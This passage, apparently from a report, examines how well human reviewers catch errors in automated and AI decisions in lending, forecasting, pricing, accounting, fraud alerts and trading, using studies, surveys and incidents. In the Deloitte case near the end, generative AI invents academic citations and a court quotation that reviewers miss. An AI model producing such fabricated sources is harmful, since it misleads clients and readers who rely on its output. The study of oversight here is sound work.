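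According to LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source*, applicants may have to submit payslips or tax forms, or the company may check their income electronically through an outside provider. If the result is unsatisfactory, LendingClub may deny the loan or ask for more information. The description does not mention employees changing the interest rate.

LendingClub also verifies applications for three reasons other than random selection: something in the applicant's credit profile or application, conflicting or unusual details (such as a high income for the stated job), and suspected fraud. It has verified income or its source on 69.6% of the loans issued since 2008, so many of the verified borrowers may not have been chosen at random. Borrowers with suspicious applications could have received higher rates and defaulted more often even if no employee noticed anything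 that the software had missed. Matching borrowers on their credit details solves this problem only if those details include whatever looked suspicious.

Borrowers can also drop out during verification. Harvard's D3 cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification did not get past manual review, some because they never responded to the request. The verified borrowers who received loans had all responded and passed, so they may have differed from the rest in ways that a credit file does not show.

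Verifying an applicant's claims is a useful control, but the algorithm can misprice a loan even when every claim is true. In the invoice example, verification would be like confirming that the supplier exists. It becomes oversight of the algorithm when the employee can see the algorithm's decision, judge whether it makes sense and change it. *Second Opinions* assumes that employees did this. It also says that some rate increases may reflect caution instead of better information, so the employees may have shown less skill than its main finding suggests. A reviewer who raised everyone's rate would charge risky borrowers more appropriately but overcharge safe ones.

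LendingClub is automating this step as well. *LendingClub streamlines document verification to seconds with AI* (McDonald, 2025) reports that the company was piloting AI for document verification in December 2025.

### Earlier comparisons of loan officers and models

Researchers were using lending records to compare people with models well before the current systems. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) studied another Chinese small-business lender, which assigned borrowers to officers at random. Liu trained a model to predict repayment and used it to shift larger loans to the borrowers most likely to repay. This raised the lender's estimated profit by at least 38% on held-out data.

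In the model, 147 variables were strong predictors of repayment, while individual officers appeared to use between 25 and 56. Officers also overreacted to striking figures in a borrower's accounts and lent these borrowers too little, but the same figures prompted them to find out more, for example by telephoning the borrower. Liu's best-performing model was trained on the decisions of the officers who were best at gathering soft information, and it did better than people or the original model alone.

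VoxEU's *Why hire loan officers* reports that the average officer at one lender brought in more annual profit than an algorithm using only the borrower's recorded data would have, and that the difference was three times his pay. This conflicts with Liu's result, since Liu's algorithm also used only recorded data. The officers, borrowers and algorithms all differed, however, and a good model is more likely than a crude one to outperform a person.

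A log can also show how predictable people's changes are. At the bank in *Managers versus Machines* (2022), a scorecard gave each company a preliminary risk rating and a manager set the final one. A model predicted the final rating with more than 95% accuracy. The managers also seemed to use less discretion over time, perhaps because the scorecard had improved or because they had come to rely on it. High predictability doesn't mean that the managers were right, since a model can also learn to predict consistent mistakes.

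Results from ordinary times may also understate what people contribute in a crisis. Khoei found that during the pandemic, default rates on automatically underwritten car loans rose substantially relative to those on human-underwritten loans, especially among riskier borrowers. The software had been trained on data from a period without such a shock. A lender that had evaluated its underwriters only in 2019 could have concluded that it did not need them.

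### Changes to demand forecasts

Forecasting records avoid the worst problem with loan records, because researchers can compare both the software's forecast and the planner's version with actual sales. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. On average, the companies changed 75% of the software's forecasts, and one, a food manufacturer, changed 91%. Another, a pharmaceutical company, held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

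At the three companies that were not retailers, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, probably because planners made them only when they had a good reason. Small changes made little difference and sometimes made forecasts worse. Some planners seemed to adjust forecasts slightly just to show they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early and approve the later ones with little scrutiny.

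Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it. In more than a third of the increases, planners raised a forecast that was already too high. If the companies had made only the downward changes, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They don't think most companies could ban increases altogether, and recommend making them more carefully and with better market information.

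When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, rather than the most likely sales, and calling the result a forecast. A planner who changed 500 to 550 for this reason might have been doing useful work, even if customers bought exactly 500. A firm has to know what its employees are trying to achieve before it can count their overrides as mistakes. The retailer couldn't show that its planners had succeeded either, because it had never checked whether their changes led to too much or too little stock.

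Reasons are an important part of an override log. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reason for each change, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

More recently, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to do harm, and large reductions usually helped. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Instead, planners seemed to react to cues that had little or no bearing on future sales. A statistical correction for the planners' usual bias improved the adjusted forecasts.

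Planners do sometimes know something useful. At a large retailer studied in *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, managers improved forecasts when past data was scarce or conditions were very uncertain, but made them worse when they were under pressure from colleagues or had the wrong incentives. The suppliers in the slider trial likewise did best with customers who had little public information about them. Planners who change three-quarters of all forecasts are probably not limiting themselves to such cases.

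### Managers who kept their own prices

Some logs show why people override software but not whether each override was right. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara between 2010 and 2013. Software recommended the price cuts that would bring in the most revenue, but a manager for each country made the final decision. When Zara tested the software in two countries in 2008, clearance revenue rose by 5.8%.

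In the first sale studied, managers followed 61.0% of the software's price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries with franchises. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. Before they had the software, they had cut the price of anything that seemed unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. They apparently kept doing so, although a shop can sometimes earn more by leaving a few items unsold. Managers earned more when revenue rose, so bad incentives do not explain these cuts. The old reports had focused on stock, and the new screen still displayed the same stock figures prominently.

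With each additional group of products to price, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. A heavy workload can therefore push people back to old habits or lead them to leave the decision to the software.

In 2011 Zara added a figure to the managers' screen showing how much revenue they had earned relative to the value of their initial stock, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure from the same week a year earlier. The rate at which franchise managers followed the software then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. Managers apparently got little use from the figure until they had something to compare it with.

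The increase was largest among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, at 15.3 points. Those who had followed it most became 4.7 points less likely to follow it. Some of this may be due to chance, because people with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next.

Revenue also improved over these years, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not measure whether each override gained or lost money. Following the software more often is a sensible goal when a test has shown that its prices are better on average. But how often managers follow it is a poor measure of oversight, because a manager who accepted every price unread would score 100%.

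### Accountants and the AI's stated confidence

Accounting software can display a confidence level for each entry, so a log can show whether people step in more often when confidence is low. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) used records of hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms to study accountants who use generative AI. Firms that used the AI closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. Adoption was not random, so these may have been better-organised firms that would have closed their accounts sooner anyway.

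Experienced accountants intervened when the AI's confidence fell. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain, and they gained less from using it. Less experienced accountants may also err by using the AI's suggestions too little, the researchers told CFO Dive. In their survey, 62% of accountants worried about errors and inaccuracy.

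The difference between senior and junior staff suggests that reviewers need to know what to check and how to correct errors, in addition to seeing a confidence score. A log of interventions can't show whether the senior accountants' changes were right. Reviewers who step in only when confidence falls will miss errors like the one in the invoice example, where the AI had read the document correctly.

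### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

Reviewing alerts has the same blind spot as lending, but it is easier to overlook. When software flags a payment as suspicious, an investigator either passes the alert on or closes it. Closing it is an override, because the investigator has rejected the software's warning. The firm learns less about the alerts that investigators close than about the ones they pursue.

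Suppose investigators review 1,000 alerts, close 950 and pass on 50, of which 30 turn out to be real. The log shows that 60% of the alerts they passed on were justified, but not how many real cases they closed. To estimate this, the bank could ask someone who doesn't know the original decisions to review a random 100 of the closed alerts. If 2 of these are real, the investigators probably closed about 19 real cases.

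| | Real cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 30 | 20 |
| Closed | about 19 | about 931 |

The investigators' catch rate is then about 98%, because they closed 931 of the 951 false alarms. Their false override rate is about 39%, because they also closed 19 of the 49 real cases. A bank that measured only how efficiently its staff cleared false alarms would rate their work as excellent.

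The estimate is rough because only 100 alerts were rechecked. Finding 2 real cases among them is compatible with anything from about 2 to 67 among all 950, so the false override rate could be anywhere from 7% to 69%. The bank would need a much larger sample to know whether its investigators were improving. It would also have to test some payments that never triggered an alert, because the records of investigators' decisions cover only payments the software flagged.

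## What interviews and surveys show about everyday review

Interviews can show how a case reached an employee and what the employee thought the job was. Override logs record the employee's decision but rarely include these details. Interviews are much less useful for measuring results, because people can describe how they check but seldom know how many errors they miss. The researchers and pollsters had no list of correct answers, so none of them could measure what share of errors employees caught.

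### A traffic light for loans

In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, and staff of the credit bureau Schufa and the German financial supervisor BaFin.

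The bank's software combines the bank's own data on an applicant, such as income, spending and account history, with a credit bureau's score. It then applies rules based on management's instructions and shows the front-desk adviser a coloured light.

| Light | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The applicant looks creditworthy | The adviser should generally approve the loan |
| Red | The applicant does not look creditworthy | The adviser should reject the application |
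| Yellow | The software cannot reach a clear recommendation | The adviser contacts a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently |

The yellow light is a form of escalation that gives the analyst real authority over the decision. But it only helps when the software rates a case as uncertain. If an applicant's income is wrong in the system and the light turns green, no analyst sees the case unless the adviser notices the mistake. The invoice system in the earlier example had the same weakness, since it assigned high confidence to a payment that nobody had approved.

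### Applicants who don't fit the form

Advisers can also depart from the recommendation or bypass the software. One banker recalled a home loan to parents on parental leave, which the banker had never expected to make. An employee found the parents' situation understandable and suggested handling everything manually. Another adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the software classified him as having no current income.

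Online forms make such cases harder to spot. One interviewee complained that the forms have no free-text field, so a customer can't explain anything the bank hasn't asked about. In a branch, an adviser can help. Züger and colleagues warn that as lending moves online, applicants may become the only people who interact with the system, and its recommendation will depend on how well they describe their own finances.

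These are good examples of soft information, but they don't show how often exceptions turn out well. The interviewees chose which cases to describe, and people probably remember their sensible exceptions better than their bad ones. We also don't know whether the parents repaid.

The same freedom can also hurt customers. A business adviser said colleagues in the credit department turn down customers the adviser considers sound because the bank once had a default in the same industry. A financial researcher heard a lender's representative tell a conference that the bank would reject a loan that looked good if the employee had a bad gut feeling about it.

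The bank will eventually learn whether the parents repay, but not whether the customers it refused would have repaid, so the analyst's rule of thumb persists. An override log may not help either, because when staff bypass the software altogether, there may be no recommendation to compare with their decision.

### Rules that staff called AI

Interviewees said the lenders' software used fixed rules, not machine learning. Managers explained this clearly, but some of the staff who worked most closely with the software called it AI. The adviser who described the man awaiting his pension said "the AI" would always reject such a case. Some experts directly involved in lending greatly overestimated what the software could do.

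The confusion matters because fixed rules and trained models need different checks. If a rule treats a man with a large severance payment as having no income, it will do so every time, and the bank can correct the rule or add a field to the form. But an adviser who believes the software has learned from thousands of similar borrowers might assume the red light is justified. The study is also weaker evidence about people who review machine learning or language models, which are harder to inspect.

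Züger and colleagues identified other influences on reviewers, including incentives and how a bank treats mistakes. Advisers whose bonuses depend on how much they lend may take more risks, while those who fear punishment for a bad decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. The interviews suggest that these influences exist but can't show how large they are. The Chinese lender's records, which link sales pressure and busy hours to worse decisions, are better evidence of the size of such influences.

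### Nine roles for a person

Firms involve people in automated decisions for many reasons besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles, and one person can fill several. The lending examples in this table are illustrations.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example at a lender |
|---|---|---|
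| Corrective | Fix errors, biases and outputs that don't suit the situation | An officer approves a good borrower whom the software rejected |
| Resilience | Take over when the system fails | Staff decide by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An officer explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | An applicant can talk to someone about the case |
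| Accountability | Bear responsibility | A named manager answers for bad loans |
| Stand-in | Show that a human took part | The file contains an employee's signature |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A large loan waits a day for approval |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | The bank retains an adviser whose work it could automate |
| Interface | Help people use the system | An adviser helps a customer fill in the form |

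The catch rate measures only the corrective role, so a firm can have a good reason to involve a person who catches nothing. At the German savings bank, for example, customers trusted advice more because a banker had taken part. Presenting one role as another is a problem, however. The clerk who approved the $38,000 invoice gave the firm a signature and someone to blame, but the firm told its auditor that the clerk was there to stop errors. Züger and colleagues recount that Crootof and her co-authors criticise organisations that use people to absorb liability without training them or explaining their purpose. The signature may not change a decision's legal status either, since the EU's top court held in its SCHUFA ruling that a decision drawing strongly on an automated score still counts as automated.

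The German researchers propose a tenth role, *special case handling*, in which a person recognises cases the system cannot deal with and handles them another way. They also want to widen the resilience role to cover the yellow light, because the software hands over the decision when it is uncertain, not when it has broken down.

Recognising that a system shouldn't handle a case at all takes different skills from correcting its output, although the corrective role arguably already includes adapting an output to an unusual situation. An adviser who knows what the software leaves out can recognise such a case before the software has recommended anything.

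### Running a process and overseeing it

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes controlling a process from overseeing its control. Control includes whatever directly steers the process, such as software that sets prices and an analyst who approves them. An overseer watches this system from outside and can change it or take it out of service. A person who takes part in every decision is therefore part of the control. Laux and Baum make a similar argument about compulsory approvers.

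By this definition, the accountant in the invoice example is part of the control when she approves or holds a payment. She comes closer to oversight when her log of four similar holds leads the firm to correct the AI's outdated limit. Someone also needs to oversee her work, because she can get tired or make mistakes.

The distinction comes from control theory, not from the managers. Salgado-Criado interviewed ten managers from airlines, hotels, banks and retailers in Spain between March and May 2023, and also interviewed a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist. The managers used "oversight" for anything from making decisions to monitoring and handling exceptions, so two firms that say they oversee their AI may be doing quite different things.

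Volume is one reason to separate the two jobs. Each day, a hotel chain's software may set a price for every combination of hotel, room type, rate and future date. With 50 hotels, five room types, four rates and 365 dates, that makes 365,000 prices a day. Nobody can check them one by one, so the overseer watches overall figures such as revenue per room and looks at individual prices only when the system flags them.

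The managers often stepped in because the AI was optimising for the wrong goal, even though it was working as designed. One retailer's algorithm maximised profit margins when shops needed to clear excess stock, so staff changed the model. A hotel company's software kept selecting photos of young girls in swimming pools for travel websites. The photos brought in bookings, but the marketing manager thought they didn't suit the brand. A reviewer who checked these outputs only against each algorithm's target would have missed both problems.

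At a bank, by contrast, the software was clearly wrong when it labelled a customer's message "joyful". The customer had sarcastically told the bank that it must be proud of what it had done, so a reviewer sometimes needs to read the original message as well as the label.

According to Salgado-Criado, firms examine many individual cases when a system is new and move to overall figures once it has proved reliable. This saves time, but a manager who sees only averages could miss a rare and expensive mistake. Firms also tend to judge analysts by business results, which are a poor guide to the quality of their reviews. One interviewee noted that a dress can be priced well and still not sell because it is horrible.

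Ten interviews can reveal problems like these but can't show how common they are. The interviews also took place before firms began using AI agents widely.

### How much output firms check

In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said that employees checked 20% of it or less.

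Accounting Today's *Humans* repeats both figures without their date. McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in the second half of July 2024, so the answers describe an earlier generation of tools. They also cover many industries and kinds of content, including chatbot replies and marketing images. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to report that employees reviewed everything. The 27% is a share of respondents, not of AI output, so we can't use it to estimate how many loan summaries or ledger entries a finance department reads.

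In May and June 2026, McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). One question was whether their organisation had determined how and when a person needs to validate AI output. Firms that attributed at least 5% of their operating profit to AI, and called its value significant, were more likely than others to have done so. These firms also spend more on AI and redesign more of their work, so the survey can't show that planned review raised their profits.

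Surveys like this rely heavily on senior people. Of the 2026 respondents who used AI in their own work, 654 were top executives, while only 195 were individual contributors, meaning employees who don't manage others. The two groups may see review differently, since an executive may know that the firm requires it without knowing whether anyone has time for it. Among middle managers and individual contributors, 47% reported at least one strain from AI, such as mental fatigue or feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

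Comments from accountants suggest that daily practice can differ from written rules. David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, told Accounting Today that the most common mistake he sees is users copying and pasting small details the AI made up, without reading them. He estimated, from impression rather than a count, that this made up 95% of the errors he had seen, and added that he had seen few serious errors.

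Some AI use never reaches a reviewer because the firm doesn't know about it. In a study by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, 21.7% of professionals had no reservations about using AI without asking permission, almost as many as the 22.4% who said they asked. Managers who answer surveys about review can describe only the AI use they know about.

Human review does sometimes catch AI errors. Gina Montgomery of the accounting firm Armanino described a medical client whose purchasing AI misread a unit field and ordered 20 cases of gloves instead of 20 boxes. A manual review caught the mistake. But interviewees can only describe errors that somebody eventually noticed, so their accounts can't establish what share of errors review catches.

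A survey could find that every firm reviews every output and still not show how many errors those reviews catch. Two firms could both truthfully say they review everything while one catches 70% of its errors and the other 10%. Asking the reviewers how well they do wouldn't reliably answer this either, since managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues were poor judges of whether they needed a second reviewer.

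### What supervisors' surveys ask

Central banks and financial supervisors have newer figures, but these mostly concern how much freedom firms give AI. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey on 26 October 2026. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that the survey put AI adoption at 86%, up from 75% in the Bank of England's 2024 survey.

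凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times story, reports that 80% of firms surveyed had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the survey, so 2% is roughly two firms. The 2% figure in the 2024 survey was the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, not the share of firms, so comparing the two can't show whether autonomy has grown.

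Surveys can get very different results when they ask different questions. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The samples differed, but so did the wording, and an agent that sorts emails unaided has some autonomy but not much. Neither figure measures whether anyone examines the agents' work afterwards.

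The British survey is more informative about whether reviewers could do the job. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. Reviewers at firms without that understanding may not know where the system tends to fail, as the German advisers did when they spotted unusual applicants.

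In the CCAF's global survey, 55% of financial firms named the loss of human oversight as a leading risk. The share was 60% among traditional institutions and 42% among regulators. The survey ran between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). The CCAF is particularly worried about software development, where AI now writes so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective.

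Workers have also sought promises of oversight. *FinAI Assessment Comparative Research Report*, by Barslund, Guisset and colleagues, examined agreements between unions and employers in European finance. Some of these agreements promise human oversight of algorithms, but enforcement is at an early stage. Whether firms apply the agreements often depends on each company's capacity and on mutual trust.

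### Bored reviewers

Bankers have also begun to worry about reviewers' attention. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that 34% chose automation bias, 27% misaligned incentives, 21% a lack of skills and 17% unauthorised AI use. Respondents had to pick one factor, and the survey did not measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs.

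Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that people who check a system every day and find nothing wrong will "tune out". This fits laboratory evidence that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, thinks better AI has made the problem worse. He can see why staff might not verify the output properly now that it is so good that the AI seems to understand things better than they do.

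Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer expects employees to defer to the AI if their employer rewards speed. But a manager who sees only a quick approval can't tell whether the employee was rushed, bored or rightly confident.

Careful checking can be expensive. Hall gives the example of an agent that prepares a bank's loan documents in three minutes, after which a person spends 11 hours verifying them, so the bank might spend more than it would have without AI. Hall says that firms are tempted to leave such hours out when they report how well an agent works, and that they will always be tempted to remove the reviewer to save money.

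## Incidents in which the check failed

When a failed check costs a firm hundreds of millions of dollars, a court or regulator may reconstruct who looked at what, sometimes minute by minute. These accounts can show why an error that now looks obvious seemed fine to the person who approved it, which override logs usually can't do.

Reported incidents don't show how often checks fail. Suppose reviewers at one bank stop 99 of 100 wrong payments, while reviewers at another stop one of two. Each bank has one failure for newspapers to report, although the catch rates are 99% and 50%. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) mentions five mistaken wire transfers, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that had become public since 2014. Banks rarely publish the transfers they stop in time, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from those five.

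The two Citi cases and the Knight Capital case below involve ordinary software, and each began with a human mistake. They are relevant to AI review because employees had to judge from a screen whether a system was about to do the right thing. The Citi employees knew exactly what result they wanted, an advantage that many reviewers of AI lack. Someone who checks an AI's credit decision, for example, may also have to work out the right answer.

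### Three approvals of the Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was the agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, responsible for passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It intended to send them about $7.8 million in interest but sent nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

The trial court's 2021 ruling explains how this happened. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to make the payment. Staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep it inside the bank. To do that, they had to enter the wash account in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The employee who prepared the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL.

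Citibank required three people to approve such a payment. A contractor in India entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in the US gave final approval. All three thought that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough to keep the principal in the bank. The manager replied that the entry looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account. Flexcube then warned that money would leave the bank, but the staff expected some money to leave, and the warning did not state the amount.

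The approvers lacked knowledge of the system. The bank's manual listed all three fields, but the approvers checked the screen against a rule they had misunderstood. A third approver adds little when everyone shares the same mistaken belief, because their errors are not independent. When staff discovered the payment the next day, the manager at first thought the software had malfunctioned.

Three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. An appeal court ruled for Citibank in September 2022. According to Dickinson Law, the court found that the lenders had many warning signs of a mistake, including that Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. According to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders by December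 2022, more than two years after the payment.

### A trader and 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

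The trader checked the size of the order using a field that normally multiplies the number of units by the price. But the price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the figure the trader had in mind. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

| Time | What appeared | What people did |
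|---|---|---|
| 08:56 | A window listing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible | The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override, without scrolling down |
| 08:56 | A final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| 08:56 | 284 alerts about unusually large orders | The desk responsible for monitoring did not escalate them |
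| 09:07 | A separate risk system showing a large, fast-growing position in the wrong direction | The trader realised something was wrong, found the error and cancelled the order at 09:10 |
| 09:31 | Eight of the alerts, after a second team's software had filtered out the rest | The second team emailed the monitoring desk, got no reply and followed up four hours later |

By 09:10 Citi had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citi lost $48 million. UK regulators fined it £27.8 million and £33.9 million, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*.

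The warnings were hard to use. The Bank of England found that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and that the window mixed these with warnings a trader could dismiss. Most of the messages concerned individual shares. One concerned the whole basket, which had exceeded a $100 million limit, but because of the missing price data it showed only that the software could not find the total.

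The lack of readable warnings was therefore part of the problem, but it can't fully explain the error. The final confirmation was short and gave the total, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still clicked "OK". The FCA puts more weight on the lack of an automatic limit. Citi's New York desk had a hard block on a basket's total value from 2013, and the same block in London would have cancelled the entire order. Even without it, other automatic controls kept most of the $444 billion from reaching the market.

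The team that normally monitored Citi's internal orders was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it usually monitored clients' orders. As prices fell, the covering desk phoned other trading desks and searched the news to find the cause, but it did not connect the fall with the alerts about Citi's own orders in its monitoring software.

The trader's first check failed because it relied on a field that repeated the mistaken entry with a minus sign. The check that finally worked used the risk system, which showed what Citi had actually sold and so could reveal the error. A reviewer who reads only an AI's summary of its own work is in much the same position as the trader at 08:56, because the summary may repeat the AI's mistake.

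### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 it installed new software for sending orders to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check.

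The eighth server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on, so orders with this setting started the old program on that server. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades without retesting Power Peg, so the program kept sending orders indefinitely.

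When the market opened on 1 August, the fault caused 212 customer orders to set off more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

Senior employees noticed large positions building up as soon as trading began, but the account holding them collected trades from several sources, so the employees couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the account's $2 million limit. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The system kept trading while technicians searched for the fault.

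In one attempted repair, the technicians made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to understand the problem before stopping it, which they did not have time to do.

*Illusion of Control*, a 2025 paper on AI in finance, uses Knight to argue that people are too slow to oversee high-speed markets by intervening. It proposes automatic limits instead, with people handling only the ambiguous cases. The 45 minutes of trading support this argument, but people also had chances to prevent the loss without acting so quickly. A second technician could have compared the eight servers in the days before 1 August, and the SEC concluded that such a check could have averted the incident.

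Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, each containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages, though in hindsight they look like an obvious warning. Whether ignoring them was careless depends partly on how many similar messages arrived on days when nothing was wrong.

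Knight had also had a warning from a smaller incident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges, the first under a US rule on brokers' access to markets, according to an SEC (2013) press release.

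Most AI decisions about loans or invoices leave reviewers far more time than Knight's staff had. The case is most relevant to AI agents that can place orders or make payments in quick succession, because an agent may make a thousand more mistakes before a person who notices the first one can stop it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the IT system behind its penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

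DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but the errors came from two apparently minor tasks near the end of the project. In a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that its team had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The team had been trained on the importance of checking AI output against its sources. Deloitte wrote that people had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

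The client had also looked at the footnotes. Three days before the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues", according to emails released as DEWR's *TCF Assurance Review* (2025). Nine were broken links and three were page number problems. The invented books and articles had no links, so testing links could not expose them. The official also had less reason to be suspicious than Deloitte's staff. Deloitte later acknowledged it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use, according to DEWR's *Urgent response requested* (2025).

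Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University who was outside both Deloitte and DEWR, told journalists about the errors. On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked about four sources. Deloitte rechecked the report and assured DEWR the same day that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper pointed out that the report quoted a judge's words from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs. The recheck had therefore missed an error in the main text, even though reviewers now knew that the report contained false references.

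In its first corrections, Deloitte replaced an invented article about social security with a real article by the same author about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. A reviewer who confirmed that the new article existed would still need to read it to find out whether it supported the sentence in the report.

The documents that DEWR released include a later, much more systematic check, which marks each reference as "Accurate" or "Review required", with notes such as "Unable to locate article". It flagged dozens of references, many for small problems such as a wrong date. Even this check was inconsistent, flagging three footnotes that gave the wrong number for an ombudsman's report but marking two others with the same error as accurate.

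Deloitte then did a further review under its chief risk officer. Deloitte corrected the citations and the court summary, and told DEWR that its findings and recommendations had not changed. It refunded more than A$97,000, just over a fifth of the contract's original value, CFO Dive reported. In December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

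The original review did not effectively compare each citation and quotation with its source. Deloitte's letters give different accounts of why. On 2 September, Deloitte wrote that the review had followed the firm's training and policies. On 14 October, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to DEWR and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte needs to enforce its procedure if the procedure was sound and the team skipped it, but needs to change it if the team followed it and still missed invented books. The letters don't describe what the reviewers did with each footnote, so they don't establish which explanation is right.

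## What laws and supervisors require of human reviewers

No general rule in the EU, the UK or the US requires a person to check every AI decision a company makes. The EU imposes specific duties for some decisions about individuals, including credit decisions. Financial supervisors rely mostly on guidance, and in 2026 some of their officials openly questioned whether checking each decision is the right safeguard.

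### The EU AI Act

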